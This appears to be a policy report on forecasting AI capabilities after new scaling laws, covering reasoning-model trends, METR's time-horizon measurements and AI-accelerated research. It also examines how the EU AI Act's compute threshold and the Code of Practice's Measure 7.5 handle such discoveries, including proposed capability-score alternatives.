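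### Did reasoning models break the trend?

The arrival of reasoning models in September 2024 is the best recent test of how to revise a forecast after a new scaling law. In Epoch AI's data, the index rose by 4.2 points in the 15 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. Twelve weeks later, o1-preview scored 5.2 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The apparent break at o1-preview is less clear when Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 132.3 in May 2024, is included. The best score rose 6.5 points in the 14 months up to Gemini and then only 2.9 with o1-preview. The two models' uncertainty ranges also overlap, at 125 to 134 for Gemini and 130 to 140 for o1-preview. The case for a break became much stronger in December, when the full version of o1 scored 142.3. The best score had risen 10 points in seven months, more than in the previous 14.

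Epoch AI later looked for a break in the trend from December 2021 to December 2025. It fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that had set a new record. The best score grew by 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 after it, about 1.9 times as fast, though the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1. Two lines fitted better than one in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on the criterion, but Epoch AI did not compare them with a smoothly accelerating curve.

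The best estimate for the date of the break is 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview was released. Even the end of the 90% interval, 19 August, is before that release. Taken literally, this means that reasoning models did not start the acceleration.

The method may explain the early date, though, because it fits two lines that have to meet and so can't show a sudden jump. Suppose progress ran at 8.3 points a year until mid-September 2024, jumped by 3 points, and then continued at 15.5 points a year. A line through the later models, extended backwards, would meet the earlier line 3 / 7.1 = 0.42 years before the jump, in April. So this method would find a break around April if reasoning models had caused both a jump and a faster trend in September. The April break could also reflect a real change earlier in the year, and Gemini's high score in May is some evidence for that. Epoch AI found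 a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, and dated it to October 2024, just after o1-preview.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted later models' results, mainly over the following six months. For the ECI, task length and a maths index, the best predictions came from fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models, without requiring the lines to meet. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain.

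The fourth measure was WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems in which a model has five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. It showed no acceleration, although it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures consist largely of maths and programming, where a program can check answers and RL works best. Heavier RL, more inference compute and written reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, so their effects cannot be separated using these data.

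The faster trend has lasted. In Epoch AI's later figures, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In terms of the worked example, reasoning brought both a one-off gain and faster growth.

A forecaster who extended the old 8.3-point trend from Gemini 1.5 Pro would have expected a score of 154 at the end of 2026. Gemini 3 Pro reached that score in November 2025, 13 months early. Within 18 months, a discovery can therefore make a forecast wrong by more than a year.

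### Time horizons and the choice of starting year

The other widely used measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records which ones each model completes. A fitted curve then gives the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate. The horizon has grown exponentially, but the rate depends on which models the forecaster includes. In its January 2026 revision, METR (2026) estimated these doubling times:

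| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 21 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 14 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 10 months |

The choice of starting year halves or doubles the forecast. The shortest window shows the effect of a new scaling law soonest, but it contains the fewest models, and extrapolating from it may mistake the one-off jump from reasoning for a permanent trend. The longest window mostly covers models built with methods that developers have since replaced. I would not trust any of the three windows alone, but a forecaster can keep a forecast from each and see which best predicts the next few models.

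The January revision also changed the measurements. METR added tasks, removed flawed ones, moved to new testing software and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Most new estimates fell within the old uncertainty ranges. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% cut amounts to about a month of progress. Because the correction changed the horizons of older models less, the 89-day figure is probably slightly too short.

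The bigger difficulty is that the tasks are becoming too easy to measure the newest models. Epoch AI's copy of METR's earlier data gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4.8 hours, with a range from under 2 hours to over 20. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, and METR considers anything above 16 unreliable with the current tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Above that level, the measure cannot show whether a new discovery has changed the trend. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues still described the capabilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

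### When AI speeds up its own development

The worked example treats efficiency growth as fixed until someone makes a discovery. If AI systems speed up the research that produces discoveries, efficiency growth could keep rising. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its conclusions on 5 November. It judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

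The main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave a ratio of 1.4.

In the worked example, doubling the overall pace would bring the tier from 20 months away to 10, the same as a one-off tenfold discovery, and a pace 1.4 times as fast would bring it to 15. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. If compute still grows 5 times a year, doubling the overall pace would require efficiency to grow about 45 times a year instead of 3. That is so high that some of the measured acceleration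 may come from heavier use of inference compute, or from an index that exaggerates real progress. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

A forecaster also needs to know whether Anthropic had a one-off gain or a lasting rise in its rate of progress. The argument for a lasting rise, as Rodriguez summarises it in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that a research breakthrough or a new source of data could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has continued. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone also fit a single step up with Claude Mythos and no change in the rate afterwards. The steeper slope becomes visible with the unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test.

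Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

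METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, which implies that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. By that estimate, the earlier finding that AI had not yet caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress barely holds, and the uncertainty easily includes a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this risk.

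### How forecasters have erred

Forecasters have often underestimated the effects of new methods, as they did with Chinchilla's MMLU score. Thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, changed its dates within days of METR's assessment. The group forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when a company would prefer having only automated researchers to having the best human researchers without AI. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance of reaching this point before 2029. On 10 November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them now thought it likely to come in 2027, unless developers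 deliberately slowed down.

Lifland and colleagues called the acceleration very unexpected, so they were not counting progress that their old forecast had already included. It makes sense that they moved their dates earlier. The size of the change is harder to justify, because it relies heavily on one estimate for one company, with a range from 1.3 to 3. In the worked example, that range puts the tier between 7 and 16 months away. They published quickly and acknowledged that their modelling might contain errors, although they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusion.

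### Reasons to move the date less

Soon after a discovery, forecasters have too few models to distinguish a jump from a steeper trend. At the rates Epoch AI found, the faster trend gains 7 points a year on the slower one, or less than 2 points in three months. The uncertainty range for o1-preview extends about 5 points either way, and the two trends would take roughly eight months to differ by that much. A forecaster who has to decide sooner can give some weight to each explanation and adjust the weights as new models arrive.

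An average can also hide differences that matter for a particular risk. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's model an overall ECI of 166, with 170 for maths and 164 for software engineering. The six-point gap between those two scores is about five months of progress at the recent rate. For a tier that concerns cyberattacks, the software engineering score is probably a better guide than the overall score.

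Benchmarks may overstate what models can do in real work, too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. A success rate near one half on these tasks suggests a horizon of a few hours, far below METR's benchmark horizons of 16 hours or more. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that the benchmark-based horizon at an 80% success rate is 33 times OpenAI's internal one, and argues that the gap is widening. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two models with the highest ECI on real tasks from Epoch AI's work and found that neither met Epoch's standard for its own employees.

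If real work lags behind benchmarks by a constant factor, forecast dates should be later, but a discovery still brings them forward by as many months as it would without the lag. A 33-fold gap would delay the dates by about 15 months at a doubling time of 89 days, and by 22 months at 131 days. If the gap is widening, as Naam argues, progress in real work is also slower than progress on benchmarks, and a discovery that improves benchmark scores may hardly affect it. This probably applies to some dangerous capabilities more than others, because cyberattacks often give an agent clear feedback, much as a benchmark does, while office work and laboratory biology give less.

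If a discovery works by using more inference compute, the forecast should include a budget as well as a date. Suppose a model can complete an attack for $100,000 and the company is worried about attackers who can spend $100. If prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, those attackers will be able to afford the attack in three to four years.

A range is therefore more useful than a single revised date. If a new method might be equivalent to 3 to 30 times the compute, the tier in the example is between 5 and 15 months away. Because uplift studies are slow, a company that waits until the middle of that range to start one may get the results too late.

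## Compute thresholds for systemic risk when scaling changes

Forecasters who use effective compute can raise their estimates when training methods improve. The AI Act counts raw FLOP instead. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and this threshold stays the same when methods improve, even though the Act defines those capabilities relative to the most advanced models of the day. A new scaling law can therefore make the threshold less accurate at identifying the models it is meant to cover.

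### From a compute estimate to legal duties

Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the European Commission once its model has met the threshold or the provider knows that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how this works in practice. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Providers allocate compute well in advance, so they should estimate the total before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, they must report it to two significant figures and explain how they calculated it. A provider with a lower estimate must keep counting compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, in case further training takes the total above the threshold.

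The provider can argue in its notification that the model does not pose systemic risk. This usually means showing that the model will not match the most advanced ones. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the European Commission asks for actual benchmark results or forecasts, which can come from scaling analyses. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason, because the model still has the risk they are meant to reduce. The extra duties continue to apply while the Commission decides.

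Such a forecast assumes a particular training method. Suppose a provider plans to train a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, predicts from smaller models that the new model will fall well short of the frontier, and persuades the Commission. If the provider later finds a way to close the gap with further training, the facts behind the decision have changed substantially and the provider must notify the Commission again. The guidelines do not say how big a change counts as substantial.

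The Commission can also designate a model with less training compute. A scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts according to Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live*, can alert it to such a model. *Annex XIII* lists the criteria the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, the training compute and the kinds of input and output. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) points out that the criteria also include benchmarks and evaluations. A model can also pose systemic risk because of its reach in the EU market, according to Mishcon de Reya's text of *Recital 111*. The extra duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of the designation, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

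Under Article 51, a model that matches the most advanced ones has systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP and nobody has designated it. But under the guidelines, a provider currently has to notify the Commission only if its model reaches that threshold or if it makes a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. A provider with an unusually efficient model could therefore have the extra duties that come with systemic risk without having to tell the Commission. It would also have to judge for itself whether its model matches the most advanced ones, because the Commission has not said which benchmarks to use.

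### No sign of a new threshold

Article 51 lets the Commission change the threshold, or add benchmarks and indicators, to keep up with developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three months. By late November 2026 the Commission did not appear to have proposed a new threshold.

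The Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 amendment to the Act, seems to have left these rules unchanged. Summaries by Mondaq and in Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describe changes to the rules on high-risk systems, machinery and "nudifier" apps, but none to Articles 51 and 52 or Annex XIII. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI, dated 18 July 2025, do not seem to have been revised either. Mondaq dates them to 18 July 2026, but this is probably an error.

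### Which compute counts

As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The European Commission gives examples on both sides:

| Use of compute | Does it count towards 10^25 FLOP? |
| --- | --- |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Yes |
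| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a parent model that the new model learns to imitate (distillation) | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Research that only teaches the developers a better method | No |
| Evaluations and adversarial testing | No |

An estimate may be off by up to 30%, so a provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25.

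Almost all the compute used for reinforcement learning (RL) should count toward the threshold. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. By the same reasoning, the compute for every attempt a model makes during RL would count, including attempts from which it learns nothing, although the guidelines do not state this explicitly.

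Because research is exempt, the compute used to discover a scaling law never counts toward the threshold. A company could use 10^25 FLOP on experiments that show how to train a frontier model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and only the second figure would count. A practical reason for the exemption is that an experiment's compute would be hard to divide among all the models that later benefit from it.

Distillation can have a larger effect. Suppose a company trains a parent model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. It then uses the parent to generate a trillion tokens of training text, which takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Finally, it trains a model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of this text and other data, using another 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The smaller model's total is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold, although much of its ability comes from a parent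 at twelve times the threshold. The parent may still come under the rules even if the company never sells it, because the European Commission treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. It is less clear whether training a smaller model qualifies.

### When another company modifies the model

The guidelines treat everything the original provider does to a model after pre-training starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the provider has to keep assessing the risk even if an upgrade takes very little compute.

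Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model has systemic risk and the company doesn't know and can't estimate its training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. When a modification to a model with systemic risk exceeds the threshold, the modified model also counts as one with systemic risk, and the company takes on the full set of duties.

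Few companies will reach this level. When the AI Office consulted on the rule in 2025, it knew of no existing modification that would bring a company under the systemic-risk duties, according to Out-Law News. The post-training techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied can greatly improve a model, yet a company could use all of them on someone else's model and remain far below the one-third threshold. The European Commission calls the rule primarily forward-looking, but it could still argue that a modification that used little compute had significantly changed the risk. An October 2025 study from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research arm, looks at classifying modified models by changes in their behaviour instead, which seems to fit the principle behind the rule better.

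### How scaling discoveries make the threshold miss

More efficient training methods let developers build capable models with less compute than the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. If efficiency triples each year, it will take less than 10^25 in just over two years, and a single discovery that improved efficiency tenfold would bring it down to the threshold at once. Training a model with roughly GPT-4's general level of ability already takes less compute than the threshold. Qwen2-72B, which almost matched GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the threshold. GPT-4's level was no longer the frontier when Qwen2-72B came out, so Qwen2-72B did not necessarily have high-impact capabilities in the legal sense, but a model below the threshold could now be used to do whatever harm GPT-4 could.

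Growing budgets, by contrast, put ordinary models above the line. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about twice the threshold of 10^25 FLOP to train, by Epoch AI's best estimate. By July 2025, the estimate for Grok 4 was 50 times the threshold, and Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above it. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral AI's Large 2 among the early ones. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter, who had assumed that the chapter would apply to 5 to 15 companies, warned that the presumption might come to cover more than the most advanced models.

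These two errors call for opposite corrections. At the illustrative growth rates used earlier, the Commission would have to divide the threshold by three every year to keep covering models with the same capability, but multiply it by five every year to keep covering only models near the largest training runs. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities supports raising the threshold, while concern about a specific danger, such as help with building a biological weapon, supports lowering it.

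Compute used for reinforcement learning (RL) counts towards the threshold but adds little to the total when it is only a few percent of pre-training compute. A model pre-trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would reach 8.3 × 10^24 after RL on the scale of DeepSeek's R1-Zero. If Epoch AI's rough estimate of a tenfold gain from reasoning applied, it would perform as well as a model without reasoning trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP. At a larger scale, GPT-5 similarly outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks, although it probably used less training compute.

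Inference compute does not count toward the threshold, because the Act's recitals refer to activities before deployment. The larger token budgets that let models complete much longer tasks in AISI's cyber tests used no training compute. Counting inference would not help much, since a single 50-million-token attempt by a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the threshold. The total across all users' attempts would be much larger, but it would mostly measure how popular the model was.

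### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute is currently the most suitable metric for finding models that deserve regulatory oversight. It correlates with capabilities and risks, and a developer can measure it early. They propose using it as an initial filter, then evaluating the model itself to determine what safeguards it needs.

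The European Commission makes a similar case for a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which it uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose. It calls training compute an imperfect proxy for capability but the most suitable approach at present. Far more models exceed this threshold than the higher one. By July 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above it and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack.

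Sara Hooker, then the head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds were likely to fail. She wrote that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that small models increasingly outperform much larger ones. Better data, further training and more computation at inference can all improve a model while adding little or nothing to its training compute. For governments that use thresholds anyway, she recommended adjusting them as the field changes and combining compute with other measures of risk.

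Reasoning models, which appeared soon afterwards, supported Hooker's description of how models improve. By February 2025, LexisNexis listed efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning as reasons to doubt the EU's threshold. It also discussed qualitative criteria and rules aimed at developers rather than individual models. Rules for developers would cover a large company however it divides its compute between parent and student models, but could miss a small newcomer with a very efficient method. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in the German trade press, calls the threshold structurally weak because an efficient model below it can be more dangerous than an inefficient one just above it.

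Regulators still have no substitute for compute that they can use before training. A company knows its planned FLOP months before it has a model to test, and forecasts of individual capabilities are often wrong. Heim and Koessler's argument therefore still holds for early notification. It is a weaker defence of the Act, because crossing the compute threshold triggers the full duties of Article 55 as well as a closer look. If the threshold wrongly catches an ordinary model, the provider can try to rebut the presumption, but a capable model that it misses may come to light only if the Commission or its scientific panel notices it.

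### A proposal to measure capabilities instead

The Joint Research Centre commissioned *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), which would classify models by their test scores. It adapts the observational scaling laws of Ruan and colleagues, which summarise many benchmark scores with a few numbers. It keeps only the first of these numbers, which it treats as a measure of general capability.

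They tested 33 models on four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, HumanEval, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question) and MATH level 5, the hardest part of a mathematics set. For each benchmark, they subtracted the average score and divided by a measure of how widely scores varied, so that no benchmark would dominate because of its scale. Principal component analysis then gave the weights:

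score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The score uses each benchmark result as a fraction, so 73.5% is 0.735. A regulator would choose a reference model just inside the group it regards as most advanced, and any model that scored at least as high would count as having high-impact capabilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o, which scored 0.99, as an example, but noted that by July 2025 o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic choice.

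| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.83 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.4% | 44.9% | 60.3% | 82.3% | 1.11 |
| GPT-4o (reference) | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 |

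The example classifies several models the opposite way from the compute rule. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP at six FLOP per parameter per token. The same calculation gives about 7.8 × 10^24 for Qwen2.5-72B. Both models are below the 10^25 threshold but score above GPT-4o. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites the Austrian regulator's estimate of about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, which scores below GPT-4o.

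To reduce costs, a provider would run the tests in stages and could stop early if the model did poorly. In the illustrative version, a model scoring below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. Models that passed the cheap tests would also take two agent benchmarks, on fixing real software bugs and on machine-learning engineering. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, thresholds and instructions every six months, possibly with the help of an expert group. They would drop a benchmark once the top three models were within one percentage point of the maximum score.

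A provider might deliberately do badly on the test to avoid regulation. The proposal would forbid training on the test questions to raise or lower the score, and would rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to catch cheating. Detailed instructions would leave less room for careless testing, and hidden questions could show whether a model had memorised the public ones. If the regulator got a much better result with the same method, its result would take precedence. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect low scores to hurt a company's reputation, too. That deterrent is probably weak for a model close to the threshold, because losing a point or two could spare the company the extra duties and few customers would notice.

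### Problems with the capability score

DeepSeek-R1 was one of the strongest models of early 2025, but it came third from last in the example because it repeatedly ran out of tokens before answering. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the table as a proof of concept. Under the staged procedure, though, R1's 49.9% on MMLU-Pro would have ended the assessment at the first step. The proposed instructions fix the style of prompt, the randomness of the answers and the number of runs, but not the token budget. For reasoning models, the regulator would also have to set a token budget, which a new inference scaling law could make outdated between updates.

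Some of the other data look wrong. The table gives Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, 73.3% on MATH level 5, slightly above o1-preview's 73.0%, although it got only 8.3% on MMLU-Pro. Hobbhahn and colleagues filled in a few missing results statistically, which may explain the MATH score. Such errors can affect the weights as well as one model's position.

The ranking was fairly stable when they altered the data. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points changed the order of about 4% of all pairs of models, and leaving out any one benchmark had a similar effect. But random noise does not test for a fault that affects a whole class of models, such as a token limit too low for reasoning. The first component also explained only 69% of the variation between models, compared with nearly 80% in the original study by Ruan and colleagues. All four benchmarks had almost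 equal weight after scaling, so a regulator could use a plain average, which is easier to explain and puts the six models in the table in the same order.

The score would reflect a new training method as soon as a provider tested the resulting model, even if the regulator didn't know how the method worked. But it would arrive later than a compute estimate, which the provider has before training begins. The score would also follow the Act's relative definition. As the regulator raised the reference level every six months, older models would fall below it and no longer qualify, even if they were as dangerous as before and cheaper to run.

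Vanschoren addresses part of this problem in a companion study. A model below the frontier on general benchmarks can still help with a cyberattack or a nuclear attack, so he proposes a second trigger based on safety benchmarks, which test for specific harmful abilities and behaviour. Tests for cybersecurity are fairly mature, but those for harmful manipulation are at an early stage. The more expensive tests would apply only to models that reach a set level of general capability or that companies intend to use in high-risk areas. If the regulator fixed that capability level in absolute terms, an efficient new model could not avoid the tests just because the frontier had advanced.

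Neither study represents the Commission's official position. The Commission could adopt a capability score by delegated act and keep the compute threshold for early notification. This would give it advance warning and a later check on what the model can do.

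## Reporting scaling laws to the AI Office

A compute estimate or a test score can show the AI Office that a model is capable, but not how the developer achieved this or whether other companies could soon do the same. Measure 7.5 of the Code of Practice could fill this gap. It requires signatories' Model Reports to the AI Office to cover material changes in the "systemic risk landscape", and its first example is a new kind of scaling law.

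### What Measure 7.5 requires

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the measure, which consists of one long sentence and four examples. The report must contain the information the AI Office needs to understand whether and how the development, release or use of the model materially changes the risk landscape. The change must also be relevant to how signatories assess and mitigate systemic risk. The measure lists four kinds of information:

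1. "scaling laws that suggest novel ways of improving model capabilities", which the company should describe
2. an outline of new network designs that materially improve on the best existing efficiency or capabilities
3. information that helps in judging whether safeguards work, for instance that people find the model's written reasoning harder to follow
4. a description of training techniques that make it materially easier or more efficient to spread training across separate groups of computers

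Because these are only examples, signatories don't automatically have to report every scaling law. Under the chapter's glossary, a list introduced by "including" is a minimum, but Measure 7.5 uses the word "examples" instead. A company that refits its usual pre-training curve before each new model can leave that curve out. But the four examples are not a complete list, so a much better way of selecting training data would belong in the report if it changed the risks enough, even though it is not among them.

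The word "whether" also means that the AI Office needs enough information to decide for itself if the landscape has changed, so a company that is unsure about a discovery should report it.

### What "novel" and "material" could mean

The glossary defines neither word. "Novel" could mean new to the company, new to the AI Office or new to the field. The last meaning best fits a rule about the whole risk landscape, but no company knows what its rivals have found in secret, so a company could treat a method as novel if nobody has published it. Two companies with the same private discovery would then both report it, and the AI Office would learn that the result holds up in more than one laboratory.

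Some discoveries made before the Code existed show how this might work. OpenAI's charts for o1 would clearly have counted, because they showed two new ways to turn compute into accuracy. The Chinchilla result would probably count too. It used the same inputs as the older scaling law, but it showed developers how to get a better model from the same compute. The curve that OpenAI used to predict GPT-4's loss would not count, because it only described what a larger version of a familiar model would do. DeepSeek's R1 is harder to classify. Using reinforcement learning (RL) to train models to reason was no longer new, but R1 needed little compute, and that was important news.

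Under the first example, a scaling law only has to "suggest" a new way of improving capabilities, while the second and fourth examples apply only to methods that "materially improve" something. A promising result from small models could therefore fit the first example. But the main sentence limits the duty to material changes in the risk landscape, so a weak trend in a few small experiments would not normally qualify.

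Elsewhere in the chapter, a change is material if it could undermine a company's reasons for accepting a risk. By analogy, a discovery is material if it would lead a company or the AI Office to change a test, a safeguard or a forecast. The Code sets no numerical cut-off. In the earlier forecasting example, a method that improves efficiency by 20% brings the risk tier less than a month closer, which would change few people's plans. A tenfold gain brings it ten months closer. A threefold gain is harder to judge, but it brings the tier about five months closer, almost as long as the six months that can pass between regular updates to a Model Report.

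### When the information is due

| Situation | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| A company releases a new model | The AI Office gets the Model Report by the time of release |
| The full report is late | An interim report is due without delay, and the full one up to 15 business days later |
| A company deliberately changes a released model in a way that requires an update | The company completes the update before it releases the change |
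| Other events undermine the reasons for accepting the risk | The company completes the update within a reasonable time of becoming aware of them |
| The model is among the company's most capable on the market | The AI Office gets an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions |

A company can use the extra 15 business days only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must already contain the company's reasons for accepting the risk and the information under Measure 7.5, including any relevant scaling law. The test results and the description of the model can come later.

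Updated reports must also contain the Measure 7.5 information. The AI Office receives an update within five business days of the company's internal approval, so a slow approval process delays the update. A company may skip the six-monthly update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if it qualifies as similarly safe to a model that has already been through the process. Under the first exception, the six-monthly update would not be due if a company discovered a powerful new method but had not applied it to its current model.

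### How the wording changed

Under the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), signatories "may also work on scaling laws" that predict what larger models will be able to do, but they did not have to. The planned contents of safety reports included neither scaling laws nor better algorithms. The draft did require companies to notify the AI Office if they had strong reason to believe that a substantial systemic risk might materialise, whether or not there was a release. The final commitments have no equivalent duty.

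The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission (2025) published on 19 December 2024, introduced a reporting duty. Its measure on "algorithmic improvements" required high-level details of any model improvements that would help the AI Office understand significant changes in the risk landscape. Scaling laws were still in a different part of the draft, where companies were encouraged to run "scaling law experiments" to predict when future models might show dangerous capabilities. The draft also proposed a target that 10% of the evaluations in a Model Report allow some forecasting.

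The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) removed all such numerical targets, and the chairs wrote that they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. The final version, from July 2025, lists scaling laws as the first example in the reporting duty itself.

The second draft covered improvements "to the model", which would exclude a scaling law that a company had discovered but not yet used. The final measure covers changes that result from the model's development, so it could include a law that the company found during that development. But the change now also has to be relevant to risk assessment and mitigation under the chapter, which gives the company another reason to leave it out of its report.

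### Discoveries the measure can miss

Suppose a company discovers a scaling law in January, tests it on larger models in the spring, trains a new model over the summer and releases it in October. Under Measure 7.5, the AI Office gets the company's description of the scaling law in October, nine months later. By then, the company has decided how to test the model and which safeguards to use.

Another part of the Model Report could provide earlier warning. Under Measure 7.3, a company must describe, at a high level, the techniques it intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ from current ones. If the company in this example released a different model in June, its report should give the AI Office some idea of what to expect. But the company could describe the capabilities it expects without explaining the scaling law behind the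 forecast. Its plans may also change, as the chapter notes.

Providers that have not signed the Code would probably not volunteer a secret scaling law. CSET judged that the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice, so such a provider could follow ordinary practice without reporting one. Small signatories may give less detail where their size and capacity require it. This is reasonable for most of the report but awkward for scaling laws, because a small company with a very efficient method may have made the most important discovery.

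Some findings have no obvious connection to a particular model. A research team might find a new scaling law in small experiments and never use it in a product, or a company might decide that a method is too dangerous to use. Neither case produces a Model Report, although a rival could later make the same discovery and use it. Academic researchers have no duties under the Code, but they usually publish their results.

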